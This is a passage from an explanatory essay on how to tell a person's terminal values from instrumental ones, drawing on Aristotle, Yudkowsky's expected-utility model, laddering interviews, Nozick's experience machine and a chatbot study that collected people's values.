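# How to identify a person's terminal values, and why they are hard to tell from derived ones

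## What it means to value something for its own sake

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person values because they expect it to bring about something else they value. Money is the standard example of an instrumental value, since hardly anyone would want it if it couldn't buy anything. Happiness, knowledge and the welfare of one's children are common candidates for terminal values. Some writers say "final", "intrinsic" or "core" instead of "terminal", usually with the same meaning.

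People often cannot tell which of their values are terminal and which are derived. Someone may be sure that they value their career or reputation without knowing whether they would still value it if it led to nothing else. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways of finding out. A person can introspect and consider imagined cases, or revise their principles and judgments until the two agree. An observer can infer preferences from the person's choices. A more speculative proposal is to work out what the person would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Some people doubt that anyone has a fixed set of terminal values to find.

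Suppose a woman makes a mistake in a client's accounts that nobody else notices, and she reports it and loses her bonus. When a colleague asks why, she says that people have to be able to trust one another. Her answer makes honesty sound like a means to trust. But perhaps she would have reported the mistake even if it had no effect on trust, and gave that answer because it is what people usually say.

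### Why a chain of ends has to stop

The classic argument that people must value something for its own sake comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He starts with crafts that serve other crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding in war serves strategy, which aims at victory. People pursue each lower end for the sake of the higher one. If they chose everything for the sake of something else, Aristotle argues, the process would go on to infinity and their desire would be "empty and vain".

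Aristotle hopes to find a single chief good, but the regress argument alone does not establish one. Every chain of ends may stop somewhere without all of them stopping at the same place, just as every child has a mother although no one woman is the mother of all children. He allows for this later in Book I, where he says that if there are several final ends, the good he is looking for is the most final of them. The argument also does not rule out circles. A person might want health in order to work, work in order to earn money, and money in order to stay healthy. This series is not infinite, but it never reaches anything the person wants for its own sake. To rule out such circles, one has to add the plausible premise that they leave desire as empty as an infinite series would.

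The same argument has an everyday form in the why-chain, in which a person is asked repeatedly why they value something. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the example of a person who says that it is good to help others in time of need because it is good that their needs be satisfied. Asked why that is good, the person might say that it brings those others pleasure. Asked what is good about pleasure, and so on, the person can sooner or later answer only that it just is. The entry explains that the chain must stop because if one thing derives its goodness from another, and that from a third, something must have goodness that it does not derive. This explanation doesn't depend on the fact that people tire of such questions.

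Some philosophers question whether anything has value for its own sake. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that what is an end in one context is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley argued in 1965 that all value is extrinsic, meaning that a thing has value only through its relation to something else. Part of his case was that even if a thing did have value for its own sake, we could not know it, so such value could play no role in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our ignorance would leave open whether anything has such value. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it is less help to someone trying to find out which of their own values are terminal, because their difficulty is how to know.

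People add to the confusion by using "terminal" loosely, for an end that is merely the last one under discussion. *Terminal Value*, a wiki page on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a student whose terminal value is getting a job, though few students would want a job that led to nothing else.

### The penicillin model

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make the distinction exact. He begins by observing that English uses one word for two things. A man whose sister has pneumonia will say that he "wants" to save her and that he "wants" to give her penicillin, but he wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to help save her. As a first attempt, Yudkowsky says that instrumental values are desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values are desirable without any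 such condition. The distinction also matters to his proposal for extrapolating what people would want if they knew more.

He then raises a difficulty for his own definition. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would weep, but he would not give her the penicillin. His wish to save her therefore depends on consequences, so by his definition it was never a terminal value. That conclusion defies common sense, since nobody saves a sister *because* they believe that no black hole will follow.

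At this point Yudkowsky gives up on English and sets out a small model of an ideal decision-maker. It has a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and a list of actions (give penicillin, withhold it). A utility function assigns each outcome a number, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome under each action: with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action:

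Give penicillin: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

Withhold penicillin: (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

The decision-maker picks the action with the higher score, its expected utility, and gives the penicillin. Terminal values are in the utility function, which assigns utility to outcomes rather than actions. Penicillin isn't in that function, so its score of 0.9 comes entirely from the decision-maker's concern for the sister and belief that penicillin works.

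This model makes the black hole case easier to handle. An outcome in the model is a whole course of events, so "the sister recovers and the Earth is destroyed" is one outcome with one utility. Suppose, using figures that are not Yudkowsky's, that an outcome gains 1 point if the sister recovers and 1,000 points if the Earth survives. Saving her and losing the Earth yields 1 point, while letting her die and keeping the Earth yields 1,000, so the decision-maker withholds the penicillin. Her recovery still adds 1 point to every outcome that contains it. The Earth's survival outweighs her recovery but is not the reason her recovery counts. Penicillin adds no points, so two outcomes that differ only in whether she had the injection get the same score. Yudkowsky's first definition failed because it treated a value that other values can override as if it depended on them.

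This simple form of the model has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They appear once the model includes a network of causes. If a state B tends to lead to C however one reaches B, a person who wants C can save effort by aiming at B first. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only a convenience of this kind, which a planner should drop wherever the regularity fails. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket wants to get into the car, but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel to do it.

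Instrumental value therefore depends on beliefs about cause and effect. If the decision-maker comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, taking penicillin may score lower than going without it. The decision-maker would then avoid penicillin, even though their utility function has not changed.

The model also exposes the flaw in a familiar argument that everyone is selfish underneath. According to this argument, a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. When someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, the defender answers that such a mother must still have attached more importance to that choice than to the others. Yudkowsky points out that this answer changes the subject from utility, which concerns the outcomes the mother cares about, to expected utility, which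 is how she scores each action. Every deliberate choice comes from the chooser's own scoring, so this doesn't tell us whether she cared about her son's life or her own feelings. The honest woman's colleague could make the same mistake by saying, "You only told the truth because it mattered to you," which is true whatever her motives were.

### Ends, and where their goodness comes from

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates two contrasts that philosophers had often merged. The contrast between final and instrumental goods concerns whether people value a thing as an end or for the sake of something else. The contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source. In her vocabulary, "intrinsic" therefore does not mean the same as "terminal", because a person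 can value something as an end even though its goodness depends on circumstances outside it.

Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not take a plastic parka instead, even if the parka keeps out the cold better, and they may list the coat with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. But nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further and suggests that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value it for its own sake because of that history, and that the world would be worse if somebody destroyed it.

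Tucker rejects these examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. He argues that if the pen has final value, it has it because it was useful, and it was useful because what it brought about had value. "Because" carries over from one step to the next, so the pen has its value because something else has value, which makes its value derivative and not final. One might answer that the pen's value rests only partly on the value of other things. Tucker responds that the same is true of a knife, whose usefulness depends partly on its shape, and nobody would call a knife's usefulness final for that reason. He thinks the pen has sentimental value, which he distinguishes from final value.

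This is a strong objection to counting the pen as a final good, but it settles less about whether people value the pen for its own sake. Suppose a curator who looks after the pen stopped caring about emancipation. If she would then stop caring about the pen too, she values it because of something else. If she would still care about it, the pen has become an end for her, however her attachment began. Honesty can also start as a means and become an end. A child may learn to tell the truth because his parents punish lies, and grow into a man who would tell it with nobody left to punish him.

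A value can depend on conditions without being a means to something else. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes Kant as holding that we always value happiness for its own sake, but that it is good only when a good will accompanies it. Kant's main reason is that happiness without a good will is undeserved. He does not think happiness is good because it is useful. The philosopher G. E. Moore held more generally that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that awareness of a beautiful object has great value, although awareness alone and the object alone have little or none. If people's values work like this, the points in the sister example are too simple, because how much a terminal value adds to an outcome might depend on what else the outcome contains.

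### Parts and special cases

A derived value is one that a person holds because of another value. The familiar case is valuing something as a means to an end, and many writers treat this as the only case. Langton gives the counterexample of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, which he also values. He doesn't value the ring as an end or for its effects, such as making him uneasy when he notices it while flirting. Similarly, a patient is glad of good medical test results because they are a sign of health, although they do nothing to produce it.

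Besides wanting something as a means, a person can want it as an instance of something he values for its own sake, and this is the most important other case for questions about basic values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes someone who wants to yell at a drunken reveler under his window but also wants not to act on that wish. He may simply want to avoid having rocks thrown at the window, in which case restraint is a means. But he may want to be civil and tolerant for its own sake. Holding his tongue is then an instance of civility, rather than a cause of civility later. Philosophers call his wish to hold his tongue a realizer desire, meaning a desire for something that would count as one way of realizing what he wants for its own sake.

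A value can also be part of a larger one. Aristotle says that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue for their own sake, since they would choose them even if nothing resulted, and also for the sake of happiness. Ackrill (1974), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, explains how both can be true. *Eudaimonia*, the Greek word translated as "happiness", means something closer to the best possible life, and on Ackrill's reading that life is made up of activities that are ends in themselves. Someone who acts well for the sake of such a life is already living part of it, just as an alto who sings her line for the sake of the song is already singing part of the song.

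The honest woman might value honesty in this way. Suppose she cares about respecting other people and sees deceiving them as one way of disrespecting them. Her honesty is then derived, but evidence about trust has no bearing on it, because she thinks deception is disrespectful whether or not it affects trust. Other facts do matter. Poker players have all agreed to bluffing, so a bluff shows no disrespect, and she would have no reason to hold back. If she valued honesty for its own sake and saw a bluff as a departure from it, she would feel at least some reluctance.

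### What moves a person, what they can justify, and what is good

When people ask what someone "ultimately values", they may be asking what motivates that person, where the person's justifications stop, or what is in fact good. These questions can have different answers.

Terminal values, as defined at the opening, concern what moves a person. An axiomatic value is one that somebody offers as a starting point of justification, with no further reason behind it. Aristotle defends stopping somewhere. He says we must not demand the cause in all matters alike, and that for first principles it is enough to establish the fact. But a person may run out of reasons to give before reaching what they ultimately care about. According to the encyclopedia's entry on desire, people often form instrumental and realizer desires through reasoning they are unaware of. A man may therefore say "lying is just wrong",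 sincerely and with nothing to add, while what keeps him honest is a fear of disgrace that he has never put into words. Honesty is then axiomatic for him but not terminal. A value can also be terminal without being axiomatic. The woman with the accounts gives trust as her reason for honesty, so honesty is not axiomatic for her, yet she may be someone who would tell the truth without that reason.

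Whether a thing is good is a separate question from whether someone values it for its own sake. In Langton's examples, a miser values money for its own sake, although money has only instrumental value, and a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although the bear has no value at all. Neither is confused about what they want. Some theories connect the two questions more closely. Thomas Hobbes, for example, believed that a person's desire for a thing makes it good. Most of the philosophers in the debate about Lincoln's pen are asking what is good, or what it is fitting to care about, so their conclusions do not apply directly to what a given person cares about.

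### What turns on the answer for the honest person

Yudkowsky's model can show what is at stake in the case of the accounts. Let *t* be the worth the woman places on keeping people's trust, *h* the worth she places on telling the truth as such, and *c* the cost to her of losing the bonus. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that trust survives if she reports the mistake, and *q* the chance that it survives if she conceals it. Reporting has an expected utility of *tp* + *h* − *c*, and concealing has one of *tq*. She reports the mistake if

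*t*(*p* − *q*) + *h* > *c*

The term *t*(*p* − *q*) is the instrumental value of honesty, and *h* is its terminal value. Suppose *c* = 3, and a woman who cares only about trust has *t* = 10, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5. Honesty is then worth 4 to her, which is more than *c*, so she reports the mistake. A woman who cares only about honesty, with *h* = 4, also reports it, so the two look alike from the outside.

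Now suppose both women become convinced that nobody could ever discover the mistake and that concealing it would not damage trust. For each of them, *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* − *q* falls to zero. Honesty is now worth nothing to the woman who cares only about trust, so she keeps her bonus. It is still worth 4 to the other woman, who reports the mistake as before. A change in what a person believes about the facts should change how much they value honesty if that value is instrumental, but not if it is terminal.

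Many people are probably somewhere in between, since one can want a thing both for itself and for what it brings. The encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. A woman with *t* = 10 and *h* = 2 values honesty at 6 before the news and at 2 after it. She too will now conceal the mistake, because the bonus is worth 3, even though she values honesty for itself. She would report the mistake if the bonus were worth only 1. Acting against a value to gain something worth more therefore doesn't prove that the value was instrumental, for the same reason that the black hole didn't prove anything about the sister.

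The test has two other limits. First, news about trust separates instrumental values from the rest, but it cannot distinguish a terminal value from a special case of respect, because neither would change in response to the news. Second, "should" describes an ideal reasoner, whose instrumental values change with their beliefs. A human may accept the news and still feel exactly as before, and it is disputed whether human minds separate ends from means as the model does.

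The answer also affects which arguments give her a reason to change her mind. Yudkowsky's example is a quarrel over gun control in which both sides want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would reduce it. Evidence could in principle settle that quarrel, although each side tends to suspect the other of not caring whether people die. The woman's colleague, who thinks she was foolish to report the mistake, might likewise show her that clients' trust survives small concealments. That would give her a reason to reconsider if she is honest for the sake of trust, but if she values honesty for its own sake, she can accept the point and still report the next mistake.

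## Finding terminal values by introspection and thought experiment

The most direct way to learn why the woman reported her mistake is to ask her. Someone who watched her for years might never find out, because honesty and trust usually go together, but she can quickly imagine a case where they don't. She also knows things about that day that nobody else does, such as whether she thought of the client's reaction before she spoke up. And people care about some things that hardly show in their behaviour. A man may care how his grandchildren live after his death, for example, without ever having had to give anything up for it.

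In *Intrinsic Values*, the mathematician Spencer Greenberg (2018) treats a person's intrinsic values (his term for terminal values) as an empirical fact about their brain, separate from what they think they ought to value. If he is right, the woman can't learn her terminal values from a moral theory, and her own reactions are the most direct evidence she has, which is a point in favour of asking.

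Greenberg believes that most people don't know all of their intrinsic values, and psychologists have found that people often misreport their own reasons. So philosophers and interviewers seldom just ask what somebody values for its own sake. They also ask a series of smaller questions, or describe an imaginary case and ask for a reaction to it.

### Asking why until the reasons run out

The simplest procedure is the why-chain. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), a guide from the organisation Greenberg founded, contains a typical example. Jordan practises the violin to express emotions that words can't capture. Asked why that matters, Jordan says it brings a deeper connection with oneself and a release of feeling. Those matter because they bring happiness and inner peace, which Jordan values for their own sake.

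A single chain can mislead, because each answer gives one reason and people often have several. The woman's chain might run from honesty to trust, and from trust to a bearable place to work. If the questioner had asked at the first step whether she had any other reason, she might have added that keeping quiet would have been a lie. It is safer to ask for every reason at each step, which turns the chain into a branching diagram. Anything with no further reason behind it is then a candidate for a terminal value, but may not be one.

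Psychologists and market researchers have built interviews on the why-chain. *Laddering*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, traces the method to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 doctoral dissertation at Ohio State University. Hinkle belonged to a school that studies the contrasts through which people understand themselves and others, such as frank versus diplomatic. The interviewer asks which side of a contrast the person would rather be on, and why. The reason usually contains a more general contrast, which the interviewer asks about next. The "ladder" tends to end in a statement of the person's values.

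Hinkle also measured how strongly people resist changing each contrast. He expected them to resist most with the more general ones, because those have the most implications. Such resistance is evidence that something matters to a person, but it doesn't show whether the person values it as an end. Most people's plans depend on money, so giving up the wish for it would disrupt nearly everything they do, even though money is only a means.

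People's beliefs also shape their ladders. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology describes a 1997 study in which Stojnov and colleagues used laddering to ask Serbs about war and peace. The answers led to contrasts such as surviving versus being slaughtered, because the respondents saw slaughter as the only alternative to going to war. They wanted to survive, as nearly everybody does, but differed from others in what they believed peace would bring.

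*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes laddering, a marketing interview method in which the interviewer starts from differences between brands and then repeatedly asks, "Why is that important to you?" One woman said she ate less of flavoured snack chips because of their strong taste. Eating less kept her from getting fat, which gave her a better figure, and that supported her self-esteem.

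Respondents often don't know why something matters to them. Reynolds and Gutman advise the interviewer to ask what would happen without it, or to ask about a particular occasion, and they find that people usually come up with an answer. When a topic becomes too personal, the interviewer can ask about other people, return to it later, or invent an embarrassing fact about himself to put the respondent at ease. But an answer worked out on the spot may be a plausible invention, and the procedure provides no way to tell invented reasons from real ones. The interviewer also expects ladders to lead up to personal values, which gives him a reason to keep questioning a customer who simply likes the taste. Two decades later, *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) still called for more work to validate the method.

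The decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses the same question in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992). He has people list their objectives before they make a decision, then asks why each one matters. He calls an objective a means objective if it matters because it helps to achieve another, and a fundamental objective if it is one of the basic reasons for caring about the decision. For example, a company that ships hazardous material might want short lorry routes because they reduce accidents, and want fewer accidents because accidents injure and kill people. Preventing injuries and deaths needs no further explanation, so it is a fundamental objective.

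In addition to the why-chain's question, Keeney asks what the person means by a fundamental objective, and the answers divide it into parts. Suppose the woman says that she wants to treat clients fairly, and that this includes telling them about mistakes. Honesty is then part of fairness as she understands it, which a questioner who looked only for means would have missed. But Keeney's method sorts objectives for one decision at a time, so an objective that is fundamental in one decision may be a means in a wider one. It also starts from the person's own list, and in experiments, people have left out objectives they later recognised as important.

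### Imagining the thing without its effects

Unlike a why-chain, which depends on reasons a person can put into words, the isolation test depends on their reactions. The person imagines a thing without any of its effects and asks whether it still seems valuable. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenberg applies the test to money by imagining a bundle of cash on a desert island that its owner can never leave.

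Moore made the test famous in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He proposed finding out which things are good in themselves by asking which we would judge good if they existed in complete isolation. He asked his readers to imagine one world as beautiful as they could make it and another that was a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody would ever see either. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. By 1912, in his *Ethics*, he had changed his mind and thought that nothing can be good in itself unless it contains some feeling, which the unseen world does not.

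Moore's version removes a thing's surroundings along with its effects, which is too much for many values. Honesty requires somebody to be honest with, so imagining a true sentence in an empty universe won't help the woman find out what she values. She should still imagine the office, the client and the mistake, and remove only the effects of honesty.

Suppose, then, that the mistake makes no difference to anyone and that the client will shred the accounts tomorrow, unread. If she keeps quiet, nobody can discover it, and she loses no trust. She must also suppose that this lie won't make her readier to tell another, since a good habit is one of the effects of honesty. Guilt is harder to rule out, because she may only want to avoid feeling guilty, or she may feel guilty because she cares about honesty. To tell which, she can imagine a harmless pill that would erase the guilt and every memory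 of the matter. If she wanted only to avoid guilt, she would be content to take the pill and keep the bonus.

If she would still report the mistake, she can estimate how much she values honesty by imagining larger and larger bonuses, since the rule from the accounts case reduces to *h* > *c* when trust is not at stake. She also has to check whether honesty matters to her only as a form of respect. She could imagine a dying man who has asked her to bring him only good news, true or not. Lying to him would arguably not be disrespectful, so any remaining reluctance to lie suggests that she values honesty for itself.

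A reaction to an imaginary case can be strong without being trustworthy. Henry Sidgwick, who taught Moore at Cambridge, set a stricter standard in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He accepted a proposition as a self-evident axiom only if it met four conditions. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, because a strong impulse or a familiar custom can be mistaken for insight. It must be consistent with the other propositions the person accepts as self-evident. Finally, people must generally agree on it. If someone else denies it, and there is no more reason to suspect them of error than oneself, one should suspend judgement.

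Sidgwick thought the ordinary rule against lying fails this standard. People who endorse the rule make exceptions for lawyers pleading a client's case, stories told to children, and invalids whom the truth might kill, and they disagree about where the exceptions end. He observed that common sense leaves unclear whether truthfulness is an independent duty or an application of some higher principle, and the woman is unsure of much the same thing about herself.

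Because Sidgwick was looking for axioms, his conditions concern what people can justify more than what motivates them. If others deny that honesty is good in itself, the woman has some reason to doubt that it is, but hardly any reason to doubt that she values it. The rest of his advice is more useful for identifying her values. She should be clear about what she counts as a lie, take her time, and notice when her reactions to different cases conflict. This last step matters even more to philosophers who trust coherence over self-evidence.

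### How the tests go wrong

People sometimes think they have removed a benefit from the imagined case when they haven't. Greenberg describes someone who wonders whether they value a huge pile of gold coins for its own sake. They rule out using it to buy a pirate ship or make themselves king, and the pile still seems valuable. But they are still assuming, without noticing, that they could build a gold statue of themselves. The woman could make a similar mistake about the undiscoverable lie. She might be enjoying the thought of herself afterwards as someone with nothing to hide.

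People can also easily mistake liking something for valuing it. Greenberg says that someone who loves to watch kittens playing with yarn probably doesn't value this for its own sake, since they wouldn't want to spread such kittens across the universe. They may instead value their own pleasure in watching, or the kittens' enjoyment. He is right to separate liking from valuing, but wanting more of a thing is a poor test of whether someone values it for its own sake, since a father can love his daughter for her own sake without wanting more daughters.

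Someone with a theory about what is valuable may report the theory instead of their own values. Greenberg thinks he did this. After reading philosophy, he came to believe that, apart from himself and the people close to him, he valued only the happiness and non-suffering of conscious beings. He later decided that he had misdescribed his values, and that he also cared about people believing true things and about not doing great harm while trying to help. He suspects people make the same mistake when they say they do fun things to avoid burning out, or cultivate friendships to improve the world. He thinks they have several intrinsic values, find only one or two of them acceptable, and explain the rest as means to those.

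A person can also forget what a means was for, and Greenberg calls the result a value trap. His example is someone who values autonomy and goes into finance because, when young, they associate a lack of money with a lack of autonomy. After thirty years of overwork, they realise that they have given up their autonomy. Asked halfway through, they might have said sincerely that they just wanted money, but their dismay at the end suggests that they wanted it for the sake of autonomy.

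One weakness of why-chains is that they tend to end at happiness. The question "Why do you value that?" puts some pressure on a person to name something else, and most questioners accept happiness as an answer without asking again. People can nearly always give this answer, because they are usually pleased to get what they value. But they may be pleased only because they already valued it, as when a mother is happy at her son's recovery because she wanted him to recover.

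To check a chain that ends in happiness, the person can ask whether another source of equal happiness would do as well. For example, Jordan could imagine getting the same inner peace from a pill as from playing the violin. Jordan would be indifferent between the two if only inner peace mattered, so a feeling that something was missing would mean the chain had gone a step too far. The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the best-known thought experiment of this kind, and researchers have since tried it on many people.

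### The experience machine

Nozick described the experience machine in 1974 and again in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers, the machine can give you any experience you like, such as that of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would connect for the rest of your life and forget that you had done so. Everyone else can connect too, so you needn't stay behind to help others. Someone who cared only about how life feels from the inside would have every reason to accept, but most people refuse. In two experiments, 84% and 71% of participants said they would rather stay in reality.

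Philosophers long treated these refusals as proof that there is more to a good life than pleasant experience. A refusal shows that a person wants contact with reality for its own sake only if nothing else explains the refusal, and experiments have found several other explanations.

Some people don't imagine the case as Nozick described it. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave different versions of the case to four classes of first-year students in philosophy and marketing and asked them to explain their choices. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored one of its terms, for example by worrying that it would break down. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much: the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Löhr, who found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and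 in 39% of the other people who did. Still, a student who breaks the rules of the thought experiment by refusing because of responsibilities to others may be describing accurately what he values.

Another explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed asking the reverse question, whether people would leave a machine they were already connected to. Felipe De Brigard tested this on 72 students in a study published in 2010. In the version retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

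De Brigard divided the students into three groups. He told the first group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of the 24 wanted to leave the machine. He told the second group nothing about their real lives, and 54% wanted to leave. He told the third group that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% wanted to leave.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. That figure comes from the prison group, who had an excellent reason to stay unrelated to habit. The other two groups are more informative. If people refused Nozick's machine purely because they value reality, nearly everyone in these groups should have wanted to leave, but about half chose to stay.

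Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's cases treat relationships differently from Nozick's, and his own experiments suggested that this difference exaggerates the influence of the status quo. Anyone who leaves a machine after a lifetime in it loses everybody they thought they knew, so someone who stays for that reason may be acting on a terminal value rather than a bias. Weijers accepts part of the criticism but maintains that status quo bias would still have noticeably influenced the answers.

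Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there, and 55% favoured the machine. In an earlier round, about 60% had chosen it for Boris, compared with 48% of students who read a version without this history, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Choosing for a stranger rather than oneself may matter more than the history, since only 16% had accepted Nozick's machine for themselves, although these figures come from different groups of students and differently worded cases. Choosing for a stranger may well remove a bias, as Weijers intended, but it may also remove the value that a person is trying to find, because someone can want very much to be honest herself without minding whether a stranger is.

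Other philosophers have redesigned the case so that both lives are equally pleasant. Roger Crisp asks readers to compare two lives that feel exactly alike from the inside, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. Shelly Kagan had earlier described a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him. Most people think the real life is better. Rowland found that more than 90% chose it for a stranger, though he didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good.

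The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people give up nothing by choosing reality in these comparisons. Anyone who suspects that reality might matter a little has a reason to choose it, so the choice reveals almost nothing about how much they care. Greenberg runs into nearly the same problem when he asks an audience to compare two worlds. In one, everybody has 30 units of happiness because a machine convinces them every second that they are winning the Nobel Prize. In the other, people have 29.9 units and mostly accurate beliefs. Someone who prefers the second world shows only that they value accurate beliefs more than a tenth of a unit of happiness. The example of the undiscoverable lie should also require the woman to give something up to be honest, because otherwise she might choose honesty just to be on the safe side.

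De Brigard (2025) still thinks the refusals are weak evidence. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain them, and he points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. He may be right about the average participant, but an individual can consider several versions of the scenario, which these experiments mostly did not ask the same person to do. Someone who would refuse to enter the machine, and would also leave it if they were already inside, even if they had to give something up, has better grounds for thinking they value reality for itself than someone who would stay where they are in both cases. It also helps to change one feature at a time. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives the same pleasure but leaves a person's view of the world intact, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.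 A person who would take the pill but refuse the machine evidently does not object to artificial pleasure as such.

The woman can reverse her own case in the same way. She can suppose that she concealed a similar mistake last year, that nobody will ever find it, and that she could still report it and pay back the bonus. If she would report a new mistake but keep the old one hidden, even though either report would cost her the same bonus, she may be moved partly by reluctance to disturb things. She would also have to imagine away the embarrassment of confessing late.

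Asking someone what matters to them in general is easier than working through examples, but the answers may be unreliable. Weijers has found that people without philosophical training answer general questions confidently and then contradict themselves when given an example. For instance, they may deny that an event can make your life worse if you never experience its effects, and then agree that an insult behind your back does.

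### Surveys and interviews by chatbot

Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes a survey in which Greenberg asked participants to sort 60 candidate values into things they didn't value, things they valued but not intrinsically, and things they would value even if they got nothing else from them. Participants first read a short introduction to intrinsic values. Greenberg then dropped anyone who failed a three-question quiz on the concept or couldn't define it suitably. This removed about 30% of the data and left 215 people, of whom 77% said they valued their own happiness intrinsically.

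Clearer Thinking warns that the concept confuses many people and that the answers are probably only correlated with what people really value. The sample is another reason for caution, because Greenberg recruited partly through his own Facebook page and a group for effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Of the 215 people, 81 fully identified with the movement and another 66 partly did. The quiz also removed a larger share of people who did not identify with the movement.

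In Greenberg's analysis, the values that most distinguished effective altruists all concerned happiness, pleasure or suffering. He takes this as some support for the survey, since it fits what the movement stands for. But we would expect the same result if people were reporting the theory they hold rather than their own values, a mistake he says he once made about himself.

The survey is still useful for the case of the accounts. Participants rated "people trust me" and "I avoid saying things that are false" as separate items, and in the American sample that Greenberg describes in his talk, 62% counted being trusted as an intrinsic value. So when the woman says that she was honest for the sake of trust, she may already have named a terminal value. Or she may want trust for what it brings, as the colleague probably assumes. A questionnaire answer can't settle which is true. Clearer Thinking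 has since built a longer test with over 90 questions, which 2,106 people had finished by 2023, but it also relies on people to isolate each value themselves.

An interviewer can help people identify their terminal values, and a chatbot can interview far more people than a psychologist can. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to collect values from the public to guide how AI systems should behave. They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You need one that is open, and you want one that allows some intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is something you want to honour or cherish.

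In one study, a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to a difficult question, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. Many people began with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot could then ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. It kept asking what they or that other person would pay attention to when making a choice. It was instructed to check that these things mattered in themselves and not just as means. It then wrote them on a "values card", which the person could correct.

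Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. That is impressive for an interview of about fifteen minutes, but recognising a value as one's own doesn't show that it is terminal. The one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish gives some reason to doubt that the cards record terminal values. A Christian woman who began by calling abortion murder finished with a card called "Religious Adherence". The chatbot never asked whether following her religion would matter to her apart from its effects. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions, which is a question about a benefit, and the card lists the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their distinction between intrinsic and instrumental values is somewhat vague.

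Their cards are more helpful in showing how much a single word can cover. They split "honesty" into three values: qualifying your claims to match the evidence, taking care that others don't misunderstand you, and speaking in a way that feels true to yourself even when it is hard. The woman who reported her mistake could ask which of these was on her mind that day. If she was thinking about what the client would wrongly believe, she probably cares about something different from a colleague who couldn't stand to feel false. But people also pay close attention to things they value only as means, as a careful driver does to the brakes on a steep hill, so neither of them could tell from this alone whether her value was terminal.

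## Finding values by reflective equilibrium

Someone who works through several imagined cases may find that her reactions conflict with one another, or with the reasons she usually gives. The woman who reported her mistake says honesty matters because people have to be able to trust one another, yet she may also feel she ought to report a mistake nobody could ever discover. Many philosophers would tell her to look for a principle that fits most of her reactions, then revise the principle, the reactions or both until they agree. They call the result reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it even more often than they endorse it.

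### From Goodman to Daniels

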